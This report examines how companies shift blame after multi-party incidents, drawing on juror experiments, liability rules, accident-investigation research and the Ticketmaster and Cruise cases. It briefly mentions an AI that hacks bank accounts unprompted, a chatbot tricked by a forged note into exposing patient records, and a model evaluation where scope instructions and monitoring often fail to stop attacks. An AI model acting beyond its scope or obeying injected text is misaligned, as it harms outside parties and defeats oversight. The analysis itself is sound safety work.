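In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 in the second experiment, where the AI was a single system. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so adding a component did not force them to lower the user's rating. The comparison is somewhat weakened because the groups were recruited for different experiments, but it suggests that naming more technical components can make the people involved look less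 responsible.

A court has to divide the blame differently, because an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the AI's share. They asked 199 US participants to each act as a juror in two of four cases, which included a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's files. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide it again.

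In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the deployer separately, because the deployer "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". In the second round, jurors had to reassign the AI's share. Nguyen and colleagues compared the new answers with two benchmarks, one in which the deployer takes the AI's whole share and one in which everyone's share grows in proportion.

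| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| If all shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Juror's second round | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

Some of the AI's fault moved to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI (71 of 97), measured against the first benchmark. Against the second, the figure was 27% (26 of 95). The choice of benchmark is partly moral. Someone who thinks a company should answer for its AI as it does for its employees will prefer the higher figure. When one party cannot pay, courts usually divide its share among the others in proportion to their own fault, which supports the lower figure.

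Both figures leave out the cases in which jurors never blamed the AI, which were about three-quarters of the total. Fault moved to the victim or user in roughly 18% or 7% of all cases. Some jurors may have just changed their minds, since no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still available to blame. No company argued that its AI was at fault, so the study doesn't show that such an argument would persuade a jury.

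A victim could still lose a lot of money. Suppose the juror in the table were deciding a $100,000 claim where each defendant pays only its own share. The deployer would pay $30,000, compared with $55,000 if it had taken responsibility for the AI. The victim would lose $25,000 immediately, and another $45,000 if the user had no money. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing.

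### What an admission can cost

Courts and contracts give companies a reason to shift blame even when the public would prefer an apology. In the United States, people suing a company can generally use its public statements as evidence against it. An apology that carries no legal risk in an experiment may therefore lead a real company to lose a lawsuit, so the company's lawyers may prefer a reply that its public relations staff know the public will dislike.

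The rules for dividing liability affect how much a company gains by blaming someone else. Under proportionate liability, each percentage point of fault shifted to a user or supplier reduces what the company pays. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all the damages from any one of the responsible parties, which must then recover the others' shares from them. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. This would protect victims when a user cannot pay, and the deployer would gain less by blaming that user. It would not help when jurors shift fault to the victim.

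Laws treat shared liability differently. In some discrimination cases, a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, which gives each a reason to blame the other. The European Union's new product liability rules cover AI products released from 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove that the producer was careless. Under these rules, companies responsible for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, meaning that the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies will still argue over who pays, but this needn't delay the victim's compensation.

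Between companies, much of this depends on contracts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers and deployers can agree beforehand how to share the risk, or settle afterwards. One common tool is an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover certain losses of another. The companies have to specify which losses the clause covers. For example, a vendor might agree to cover losses caused by defects in its product but not those caused by the customer's configuration.

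If this clause applied in the invented clinic case, the clinics would want to call the single key that opened every patient's record a defect, and the vendor would want to call it a configuration. Neither would gain much by explaining that three companies had caused the problem together, although that explanation pointed to the right repair.

Insurance can add to the pressure. Liability policies commonly forbid the customer to admit liability without the insurer's consent. An insurer that has paid a claim can often try to recover the money from anyone else responsible, and the policy usually forbids the customer to damage that right. If the clinics announced that the leak was entirely their fault, they might weaken their insurer's case against the vendor and risk a dispute about their own cover.

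Confidentiality clauses can also prevent an honest company from giving a full account. The clinics might know that the developer's connector could carry only one key, but their contract might forbid them to publish technical details of the software. Such clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. For other details, the clinics could ask the developer for permission, and they could say that a confidentiality clause prevented them from explaining one of the causes, so that readers wouldn't mistake a partial account for a complete one.

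### Why lawyers direct the investigation

After a serious security incident, a company usually needs specialists to find out what happened, and in the United States its lawyers often hire them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. If the specialists work for the lawyers and help them give legal advice, the company has a better chance of keeping their report from the people suing it.

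These protections exist for good reasons. A company that expected every early suspicion to appear in court might investigate less thoroughly, and its staff might not speak candidly to its lawyers. Privilege also doesn't make the underlying facts secret. Plaintiffs can still question employees about what they saw, although they can't obtain an analysis if nobody wrote one.

Capital One, an American bank, tried to use this protection after a hacker obtained data on about 106 million people in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to incidents. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed an agreement for Mandiant to do the same kind of work under the lawyers' direction. Customers sued and asked for the resulting report. In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge upheld the order the following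 month.

The bank had not shown that Mandiant's report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. It had first paid Mandiant from a budget for business expenses, not legal ones, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The ruling helped the customers, but it also showed other companies that a report is easier to protect from disclosure if lawyers commission it separately, the legal department pays for it and few people read it. Restricting the report this way can exclude the engineers who have to prevent the next breach, who are among the people who would benefit most from reading it.

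Daniel Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz studied such practices in *Lessons Lost* (2023) by interviewing 69 experts and collecting data on the commercial relationships between the firms involved, then checked their findings in an online workshop. They found that insurers send much of the investigation work to a few firms, push down their fees and appoint lawyers to direct them. The lawyers often add contractual and communication steps that slow the response. They also often advise investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and they restrict access to any documents that exist.

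Interviews can't show how often this happens, and the study covers cyber incidents in general, not AI incidents specifically. But many AI incidents are also security incidents, and the same insurers, lawyers and investigators may well handle them. The finding also makes a company's silence harder to interpret, because a company may have no written account of the causes either because it never looked for them or because it did and its lawyers advised against writing them down.

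### When caution is justified

This does not mean that a company should confess on the first day, because it often does not yet know what happened. Knight and Nurse describe how the chief executive of TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company, went on BBC radio in October 2015 to tell customers about a data breach that the company had only just discovered. She admitted that she did not know whether the stolen data was encrypted, and the press and the public criticised her for it. The criticism seems a bit unfair, since she was answering honestly. A more cautious company might have waited, but its customers would have had less time to protect themselves.

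Too much detail can also harm victims. If the clinics had published the exact wording of the forged note while the chatbot was still online, more people could have used it to read patients' records. Naming an affected patient, or an employee who made a mistake, could cause further harm without making the system safer. In the Emerald interview, Coombs accepts that a company may withhold some information, including for legal reasons, but not information that people need to stay safe.

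An unfounded admission can mislead people as badly as an unfounded denial. Suppose the developer in the clinic case had apologised on the first day and promised to retrain its model. Choi's results suggest that people would have responded well. But the apology would have drawn attention to the model, and the key that opened every record would have stayed in use. Participants in the experiments rewarded companies for accepting responsibility, but could not check whether the companies had taken responsibility for the actual fault.

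A cautious company can still say what it knows, what it doesn't know yet and when it expects to say more. It should also apply the same standard of proof to itself and others. If it is too early to discuss its own configuration, it is normally too early to announce that a vendor caused the incident. TalkTalk fell short of this standard when it publicly compared its security favourably with its competitors' without knowing whether the stolen data was encrypted. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, later found significant deficiencies in that security and fined the company £400,000.

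Caution becomes concealment when a company withholds information that people need to protect themselves, or when it learns that a statement is false and does not correct it. Legal advice may explain either decision, but it does not make the people at risk any safer. It is harder to judge a company that says for months that "the investigation is continuing". That can be true, because tracing an intruder through several companies' systems takes time. It is more suspicious if the company has already changed the relevant setting, because somebody there must have had a reason to change it.

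## How does a defensive account change what gets fixed?

A defensive account can leave a fault in place if investigators believe it and look only for the causes it mentions. Studies of hospitals, carmakers and accident investigators support parts of this explanation, but none traces how a company's public statement affected what it repaired. A company might also deny a fault in public while repairing it in private, in which case the misleading statement would do much less harm to safety.

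### From a statement to a closed case

In the invented clinic case, the clinics blamed a small number of users who had deceived the chatbot. If the clinics' own staff accepted that account, the fault could survive in five steps:

1. The account sets the scope of the inquiry. Managers ask the IT team who the users were and what they typed.
2. The scope decides what evidence the team keeps. The team saves the users' chats. Nobody saves the logs of which records the key opened, and the software deletes them after 30 days.
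3. The evidence limits the causes that the team finds. The chats show that the forged note worked, but they contain nothing about the key.
4. The causes suggest remedies, meaning changes made to prevent a repeat. The team bans the users and blocks the wording of the note.
5. A remedy closes the case. Managers confirm that the old note no longer works and mark the incident as resolved. The key still opens the records of all 400,000 patients.

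Nobody in this version lies, and the IT team does what its managers asked. The loss of evidence in the second step is the hardest part to undo. New investigators a year later could still find the key in the configuration files, but they could no longer tell whether anyone had misused it before June. Lawyers can cause a similar loss by advising investigators not to write a report.

An incomplete investigation can also come before the defensive account. The IT team may have found the forged note and stopped there, and the press office may have simply repeated what the team told it. A more candid press office would not have helped in that case, because the clinics did not know about the key.

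### When to stop asking why

The team could have kept investigating after it found the note. The note exposed other patients' records because the chatbot's key opened all of them. The chatbot had that key because of decisions by three companies, including the clinics' own decision to install the connector.

Investigators can always ask another "why", so every investigation needs a stop rule for when to accept a cause and stop asking. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) lists three that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1990. Investigators tend to stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of failure that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach a cause they know how to fix.

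Any of these rules can end an inquiry at another company's boundary. The developer in the clinic case runs out of information at the vendor's tool because it can't see inside the vendor's systems. The clinics recognise a familiar event, since people often trick chatbots, and they can ban the users the same afternoon. A company that wants to shift blame can stop at the first cause that belongs to someone else, and outsiders can't tell this apart from an honest investigation that ran out of information.

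A company can often point to a cause outside itself. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) used software to search the chronologies of car recalls for suppliers' names, and classified 47% of the recalls as supplier recalls. A supplier's name in the chronology doesn't prove that the supplier was at fault, and the carmaker still chose the part and installed it.

Investigators also decide when to stop investigating by rules that have little to do with causes. For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden. According to Ben Hutchinson's summary of the paper, the investigators' rules included stopping once they had described the chain of events, once they had gone three steps back from the accident, or once they had about five fixes.

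When an incident involves several parties, a better rule would be for a company to keep investigating at least until it finds something it could have changed itself. The clinics would then have traced the incident back to the connector they had installed. They would not have to accept most of the responsibility, and a company that investigated properly and found no contribution of its own could stop there.

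### What investigators look for

*What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a 2009 study by the same three researchers, compared eight manuals for accident investigators. All eight treated an accident as the end of a complicated causal chain. The causes investigators found reflected the assumptions in the manual, and those causes typically became the list of specific problems to fix. An investigator whose manual covers people, technology and management but not contracts between companies could easily miss a problem like the clinics' key.

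In the 2010 interviews, the investigators believed that they fixed what they found, but they described many obstacles to doing so. Many stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a practical remedy at the time. Hutchinson's summary adds two obstacles that matter for multi-party incidents. Investigators had trouble speaking to people outside their own company, and managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine management's part. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 Swedish investigators, found that they spent comparatively little time proposing remedies and had little support for doing so.

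Evidence from railway accidents gives little reason to expect investigators without a stake in the result to find wider causes. Cedergren and Petersen examined 35 accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. All three boards are independent and aim to prevent a repeat without assigning blame. Cedergren and Petersen counted every sentence in each report's analysis that described a cause and sorted the causes by level.

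| Level of cause | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, equipment and physical events | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, government and relations between organisations | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The single key in the clinic case belongs in the last row, because it resulted from decisions that three companies made without anyone coordinating them. Two of the boards used a formal investigation method and the third did not, but their percentages were similar. Cedergren and Petersen suspect that the investigators' backgrounds mattered more than the method. Most had worked in technical or operational jobs, for example as train drivers or maintenance staff, and they concentrated on what they knew. That explanation is based on interviews with six people. The percentages also don't show how many wider causes the boards missed, since it may take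 several sentences to describe a broken brake and only one to describe an unclear regulation.

A Swedish hospital death shows the same pattern within a single case. In October 2010, a patient recovering from heart surgery was moved to another intensive care unit because of a bed shortage, and a nurse found the patient lifeless during the night. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) compared the reports that followed in *One event, three investigations*. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages, and the health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18. Sweden's accident investigation authority, which is independent of both and brought in five outside specialists, took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. All three placed the causes close to the death in time and space and treated them as departures from normal practice.

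A narrow report is therefore weak evidence that anyone was protecting themselves. Having investigators from outside the companies involved examine an AI incident also seems unlikely to produce a wider report on its own. Those investigators would need to know how AI companies divide their work, and someone would have to ask them to look at that division.

### Who learns from a failure

Investigators can find a cause without anyone learning from it. In *'My Bad!'*, Myers, Staats and Gino (2015) studied why people often fail to learn from their own failures. They proposed that when responsibility is ambiguous, people tend to blame outside circumstances and then put less effort into learning and improving. They also proposed that when responsibility is clear, people more often attribute the failure to themselves and work harder to improve. Workplace and laboratory data supported this.

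Responsibility is highly ambiguous in a multi-party incident, so the finding suggests that each company's staff will learn too little. But the study was about individuals, and an engineer who feels responsible may still lack the authority to change anything. There are also problems with some of Gino's other work. In 2025, Max Bazerman withdrew his support for a different paper he wrote with her, *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, after a replication failed, as he explains on the paper's Many Co-Authors page. This makes an independent replication of *'My Bad!'* more valuable, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with that paper.

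A study of heart surgery by the management researcher Vinit Desai, which at first seems to contradict Myers and colleagues, compared death rates from bypass operations in more than 115 Californian hospitals. His employer, CU Denver Business School (2015), reports that death rates improved most in hospitals where the deaths were spread across many surgeons. These hospitals tended to change their procedures. Where only a few surgeons' patients had died, more surgeons tended to leave. Fortune (2015) reports that deaths in those hospitals did not fall even after the surgeons concerned had left. Desai's paper argues that concentrated failures lead to "less thorough investigations and fewer of the systemwide changes" that hospitals usually need.

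In one hospital, half the surgeons had lost at least one bypass patient within two years. The hospital introduced new protocols, training and committees, and the next year none of its bypass patients died. Some improvement would probably have happened anyway, because deaths spread across many surgeons may partly be bad luck, which tends not to last. Death rates also can't show what the managers believed about the cause. The wider comparison is better evidence, though chance could explain some of that too.

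Desai's results and those of Myers and colleagues are compatible if what matters is whether the explanation includes the learner's own contribution. A surgeon who accepts a mistake can work on it, but a hospital that attributes every death to that surgeon has nothing left to fix once the surgeon leaves. If the same holds for companies, an AI developer would learn little from an account that blames only the vendor, however clear it is, or from one that blames "complex interactions". It would learn more from an account of what each company contributed, including the developer itself.

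Research on car recalls comes closer to how companies behave. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compares how much carmakers learned from voluntary and forced recalls. It uses data on all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. In theory, a forced recall might shock a complacent company into a thorough search, or it might produce a defensive reaction that changes nothing important. The study found that voluntary recalls were followed by a larger reduction in later forced recalls, partly because forced recalls led to shallower learning. The effect differed between carmakers with a wide range of models and more specialised ones.

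Forced recalls are an imperfect measure of learning. A company could reduce them by making safer cars or by announcing recalls before the authorities demanded them. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also be better run in general. And a forced recall is not the same as a denial, since a company can resist a recall while knowing what is wrong with the car. The study still gives a reason to doubt that compulsion alone makes a company learn. If a regulator orders an AI developer to fix one fault, the developer may fix only that fault.

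### The moral crumple zone

The other party can also be a person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In Elish's version, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water, and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Press releases from the plant's managers, the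 governor's office and the nuclear regulator led the news media to focus on operator error.

The operators made the accident worse, but the managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, and the designers had built a control room that misled the operators. If operator error were the whole explanation, the fix would be to retrain or replace the operators, and the next crew would face the same instruments. A presidential commission found a better fix despite the public blame placed on the operators. Its report stressed human failures but also recommended designing controls around the people who use them.

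A company can create a crumple zone by putting a person in charge of approving an AI system's output. Suppose the clinics had employed a nurse to review the chatbot's 900 conversations a day, and she had missed the forged notes. The clinics could truthfully say that "a member of staff failed to follow our review procedure." They could then discipline her and hire someone more careful, who would also have about 30 seconds for each conversation.

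Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested something close to this. In their first experiment, 302 people imagined working at a bank in a two-member team that made discriminatory loan decisions. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 if the other member was an AI and 41 if it was a human. Three more experiments, with 602, 296 and 601 people, found differences of 9 to 14 points, whether participants judged themselves or somebody else. This seems to be because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions, so they expect the human to have exercised the judgement.

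Carro and Lagnado's participants, on the other hand, gave an AI that hacked bank accounts a much larger causal role than its user. Both results can be right, because the hacking AI had clearly acted without being told to, whereas the loan team's mistake could have come from either member. People may blame the nearby human most when nobody knows what went wrong, which is often the case just after an incident. Neither set of experiments included a question about what participants would fix, so the effect on safety is still an inference.

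### A calculation with three barriers

How much safety a company loses by repairing only one cause depends on what else could have stopped the harm. An invented example makes this easier to see. A developer tests whether its model can hack into computers. It does so in an evaluation environment, a set of computer systems that is meant to be separate from real services. Some of the 2026 cases had a similar arrangement. Three barriers protect outside companies:

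- Isolation, which a vendor provides, should keep the model away from the internet. It fails in 1 test in 1,000.
- Scope instructions, which the developer writes, tell the model which systems it may attack. They fail to restrain it in 1 test in 2.
- Monitoring, which an outside evaluator does, should stop an attack on a real system. It fails in 4 tests in 5.

The model harms an outside company only if all three barriers fail in the same test. If the failures are independent, meaning that one barrier's failure makes the others no more or less likely to fail, we can multiply the three rates:

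1/1,000 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 4/10,000

After an incident, the developer correctly announces that the vendor's isolation failed, and the vendor halves its failure rate. Harm now occurs in 20 of every 100,000 tests. If the developer and the evaluator also cut their own failure rates, to 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000. The table gives all the rates per 100,000 tests. Its last column adds a shared cause that disables every barrier at once in 10 of every 100,000 tests.

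| Repairs | Harm if failures are independent | Harm with a shared cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 |
| Isolation only | 20 | 30 |
| Instructions and monitoring only | 2 | 12 |
| All three | 1 | 11 |

With independent failures, the developer's account led to the least useful repair. Isolation was already by far the best of the three barriers, and halving its failures only halved the harm. The developer and the evaluator could have cut the harm by 95% without the vendor's help. These numbers were chosen to make this point, and real numbers could reverse the conclusion. If instructions and monitoring were already good and isolation was poor, blaming the vendor would lead to the right repair.

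The shared cause could be a single settings file that lists the test's addresses. The isolation software allows connections to those addresses, the instructions permit the model to attack them, and the monitors ignore attacks on them. If someone adds a real company's address by mistake, all three barriers fail together. Repairing the barriers then reduces the harm from 50 to 11 per 100,000 tests, a fall of 78% instead of 97.5%. Improving them further cannot bring the figure below 10 until somebody checks the file. The vendor, the developer and the evaluator could all truthfully say that their own part had worked as configured.

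Three Mile Island had a shared cause too. Elish notes that the plant had at least two of every safety system. But after a routine test two days before the accident, a worker left valves closed, which made the pipes for the backup cooling water useless. No indicator in the control room showed the valves' position. Counting the backup systems separately would have made the plant look much safer than it was.

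### Denying in public, repairing in private

All of this assumes that a company's repairs follow its public account, and they may not. The clinics could blame their users in a press release and ask the vendor for new keys the same evening. The people who write statements and the people who repair software usually work in different departments, and the company has good reasons to avoid a second leak. American law also generally bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, so a company can fix a fault with less risk that the repair will be used against it in court.

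Concern about reputation can still delay repairs. Kelley School of Business describes a study of 3,117 US car recalls between 1966 and 2013, which found that carmakers frequently waited to announce a recall until a competitor had announced one, even for an unrelated defect. Roddel reports in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that this timing reduces the fall in the company's share price, whether or not the company intends it. But carmakers have to tell owners about a defect before they can repair it. An AI developer can often change a model on its own servers without telling anybody, so it has less reason to delay.

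A private repair would protect the clinics' 400,000 patients, but it would also leave other companies without the lesson. KC, Staats and Gino (2012) studied 71 heart surgeons who performed more than 6,500 procedures with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than their own failures, but more from other people's failures than other people's successes. If companies learn in at all the same way, the clinics' mistake would be most useful to the vendor's other customers, who may have the same kind of key.

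To tell a private repair from a missed fault, an outsider would need evidence from inside the company. In the clinic case it might look like this:

| Evidence | The clinics repaired the fault privately | The clinics believed their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Questions set for the internal inquiry | Why could one key open every record? | Who wrote the note? |
| Messages to the vendor and developer | A request for separate keys | No mention of the keys |
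| Configuration history | Separate keys soon after the leak | The same key, still in use |
| A new test with a different forged note | The chatbot can open only the user's own file | The chatbot opens other patients' files |

A worse possibility is that the inquiry asked about the key and found the fault, but nobody repaired it. The configuration and the new test would look the same as if the clinics had believed their own account. Only the inquiry's questions and the messages would show the difference, and these are the documents lawyers are most likely to keep confidential.

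A year without another incident is poor evidence that a developer has fixed the problem, although companies often cite it as such. In the barrier example with independent failures, a developer that ran 1,000 tests a year and repaired nothing would have a 67% chance of getting through the next year without harming anyone. Halving the isolation failures would raise the chance to 82%, and repairing all three barriers would raise it to 99%. You can't tell from one year without harm which of these repairs, if any, the developer made.

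### Which steps researchers have measured

The evidence is strongest for the later steps, in which investigators find the causes they look for and then fix the ones that have practical remedies. Even that evidence comes mostly from manuals, reports and investigators' own descriptions of their work, and very little of it is about AI. Desai's work on hospitals provides some evidence that attributing an incident to a narrow cause leads to a limited repair. The only support for the claim that evidence gets lost comes from the interviews about lawyers' influence on cyber investigations.

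No one has directly measured the first step, from a public account to the scope of the inquiry. Engineers could plausibly hear what their company says in public and adjust their questions, but they may also ignore it. The size of the whole effect is therefore unknown, and some of the narrowness would exist even without a defensive account, as the railway boards and the Swedish hospital show.

Dated internal records could show whether the public statement shaped the inquiry in a particular case or the inquiry shaped the statement. If the clinics' IT team had limited its inquiry to the forged note before anyone drafted a statement, the statement did not narrow the inquiry. If the team had started by listing everything the chatbot could access, then stopped looking into the key the day after the press release, the statement would be the likely reason.

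## What do earlier incidents with several parties show?

Dated internal records of that kind rarely become public. Some did after a 2018 data breach at Ticketmaster, because a regulator spent two years asking for them, and others did after a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. A third case, the October 2026 breach at the supplier Fireworks AI, is too recent for an outside inquiry to have been published, but four companies have described it from different positions. In all three cases, companies blamed another party that had in fact contributed to the incident.

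The robotaxi crash is the only one of the three cases in which an AI system's own decisions hurt anyone. In the other two, criminals broke into a company that supplied AI services. Those two cases provide little evidence about how models fail, but a lot about how a supplier and its customers explain a failure they share.

### Ticketmaster and Inbenta, 2018

Inbenta supplied a customer-service chatbot for Ticketmaster's websites, and Ticketmaster put it on various pages, including the payment page. Each visitor's browser loaded the chatbot's code from Inbenta's server. In February 2018 an attacker changed that code so that it copied whatever customers typed, including card numbers and security codes. The copying continued until 23 June. Ticketmaster warned 9.4 million customers that they might be affected, and Barclays reported about 60,000 compromised cards. These figures come from the *Penalty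 Notice* (2020) in which Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Ticketmaster.

Banks had noticed the fraud in early April. Around 16 April, Monzo gave Ticketmaster unusually good evidence. A customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, so the payment failed, and the following Monday someone attempted fraud with the same card and the same wrong date. By Monzo's account, Ticketmaster replied on 19 April that an internal investigation had found nothing and that no other bank was reporting a similar pattern. The same day, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told Ticketmaster about suspected fraud on 198 accounts.

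In early May, Ticketmaster hired four forensics firms, which concentrated on its Australian website. A Twitter user pointed out the altered chatbot code, and Ticketmaster replied, "this is not a virus, it's the help widget". Then Visa warned that malicious third-party content could be causing the fraud. Ticketmaster passed the warning on to the investigators, but the instructions they received on third-party content still left out the payment systems for Britain and the EU. Ticketmaster widened the search to all its sites on 6 June. Two days later the firms reported that they had scanned 117 terabytes and found no malware.

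The scan may never have had much chance of success. The chatbot was never hosted on Ticketmaster's systems, as the company itself later stressed, so the altered file was on somebody else's server. Making a payment on the website and watching where the browser sent the card details would have been a much smaller and more useful test. The ICO found that Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's warning to do this.

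The inquiry was therefore too narrow weeks before Ticketmaster first commented publicly on 27 June, so its public account can't have caused the problem. A more likely cause is that the investigators started with the Australian reports and followed those leads. Ticketmaster's private reply to Monzo might have made its staff less curious about Britain, but the ICO's chronology doesn't show that it did.

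After the breach became public, each company blamed a decision the other had made. Ticketmaster told the ICO that responsibility lay first with the criminals and then, "if anywhere, on Inbenta's shoulders". Inbenta's contract required it to keep the software free of malware, and Ticketmaster argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such an attack. Ticketmaster also said that Inbenta had known about a possible compromise of its code since 20 February and had given false assurances afterwards. Inbenta's chief executive said Ticketmaster had used the code on a payment page, "which is not what it was built for", and that Inbenta would have advised against this if it had known.

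Inbenta probably did know. Ticketmaster produced emails which, the ICO accepted, made it likely that Inbenta was aware of the plan to use the chatbot up to and including the payment page. But the ICO decided that this made little difference, since Ticketmaster was responsible for its own payment page whatever Inbenta knew. It found several things that Ticketmaster could have done without Inbenta's help:

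- It could have left the chatbot off the payment page, since nobody needs a chatbot to take a payment.
- It could have assessed the risk before adding the chatbot, as its own coding guidelines required. It could not show that it had.
- It could have used subresource integrity, a check in which the browser compares a file with a stored fingerprint and refuses to run it if the two differ.
- It could have vetted Inbenta more often. When the breach began, the last completed vetting was from 2013.

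Ticketmaster objected that subresource integrity would be unworkable because it would have to update the fingerprint whenever Inbenta changed the code. The objection is reasonable in principle, but Ticketmaster admitted that it didn't know how often Inbenta changed the code, so it could hardly have known how much work the updates would be. Ticketmaster also accused the ICO of judging it with hindsight. The ICO replied by citing a dozen publications on the risks of third-party code and supply chains, nearly all from before the breach. Some were general reports on cyber threats, but others, including a 2014 blog post about banks, described exactly this attack.

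The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million, down from the £1.5 million it had first proposed. The fine covers only the last month of the breach, because the law it was imposed under took effect on 25 May 2018. The regulator had also provisionally found that Ticketmaster reported the breach too late, but it dropped this finding and, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes, expressed no view either way. Ticketmaster appealed, and in 2021 a tribunal put the appeal on hold while the High Court dealt with customers' claims about the same breach.

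Ticketmaster's repairs went well beyond its account of the cause. After the breach, it removed every third-party script from the payment page except one from Google Analytics, and it introduced a content security policy, which limits the sites a page can load code from or send data to. Ticketmaster had therefore already fixed the fault the regulator would later describe when it was telling the regulator that it would be "unfair and unreasonable" to blame the company. This is the best evidence in the three cases that a company can deny responsibility and still fix the problem.

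Inbenta's account shows why a repair shouldn't be judged by the honesty of whoever suggests it. Inbenta's claim that it didn't know the chatbot was on the payment page was probably untrue, and it protected the company. Yet it implied taking the chatbot off that page, which would have protected the card details even if another attacker got into Inbenta's server. Ticketmaster's complaint about Inbenta's security was better supported, but the repair it implied would have protected customers only as long as Inbenta's security never failed again. Neither repair alone would have been enough for Inbenta's other customers, who needed both a secure server and sensible choices about where to put the chatbot. The ICO's decision does little for them because it judges only Ticketmaster's duties.

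### Cruise, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, but hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet beneath it.

Cruise's first public statement stressed that another car had hit the woman first and that its own car had braked aggressively. Both claims were true. The staff who drafted it that night may not have known about the dragging, but by the next morning more than 100 employees did. Cruise kept giving journalists the incomplete account. In meetings with officials, its staff played the full video and waited for the officials to notice the dragging. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described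 what it showed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned from another agency that the car had moved a second time. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

These details come mostly from a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, published in January 2024 with a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Prosecutors later went further, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A review paid for by the company can be critical and still be more lenient than outside prosecutors.

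The driving failure was separate from the disclosure failure, which attracted most of the attention. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Its software then followed its rule for getting out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor bump. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and checked before moving again.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reanalysed the two reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that safety engineering recommendations were outside the reports' scope, so he drew his own lessons from their facts. One is that a car should recognise a collision happening next to it and respond before anyone lands in its path. Another is that after a crash, the car needs to accurately detect where people are, including anyone underneath it.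 He also argues that pulling over is not always the safest response, because it can make a bad situation worse.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The update was meant to make a car stay put after a crash like this one instead of pulling over. It addressed the dragging, which Cruise's first account had left out. If nobody had brought that up, the obvious remedy would have been to find the other driver.

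The recall covered what the car does after hitting someone, but not how it should respond to a collision nearby, which was Koopman's first lesson. A software update also could not address why Cruise's staff had stayed silent. The federal road safety regulator partly dealt with this in a 2024 settlement, which included stricter reporting requirements and a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there was little chance to see whether the changes worked.

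The other driver's guilt did not change what Cruise needed to repair. That driver caused the first collision and drove away, and the second collision would not have happened without the first. But Cruise controlled whether its car moved again, so an account that ended when the car first stopped was defensive framing by the test applied to the clinics' chatbot. It was also more serious than the omissions in the clinic case, because many Cruise employees already knew that the car had moved again.

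### Fireworks AI, 2026

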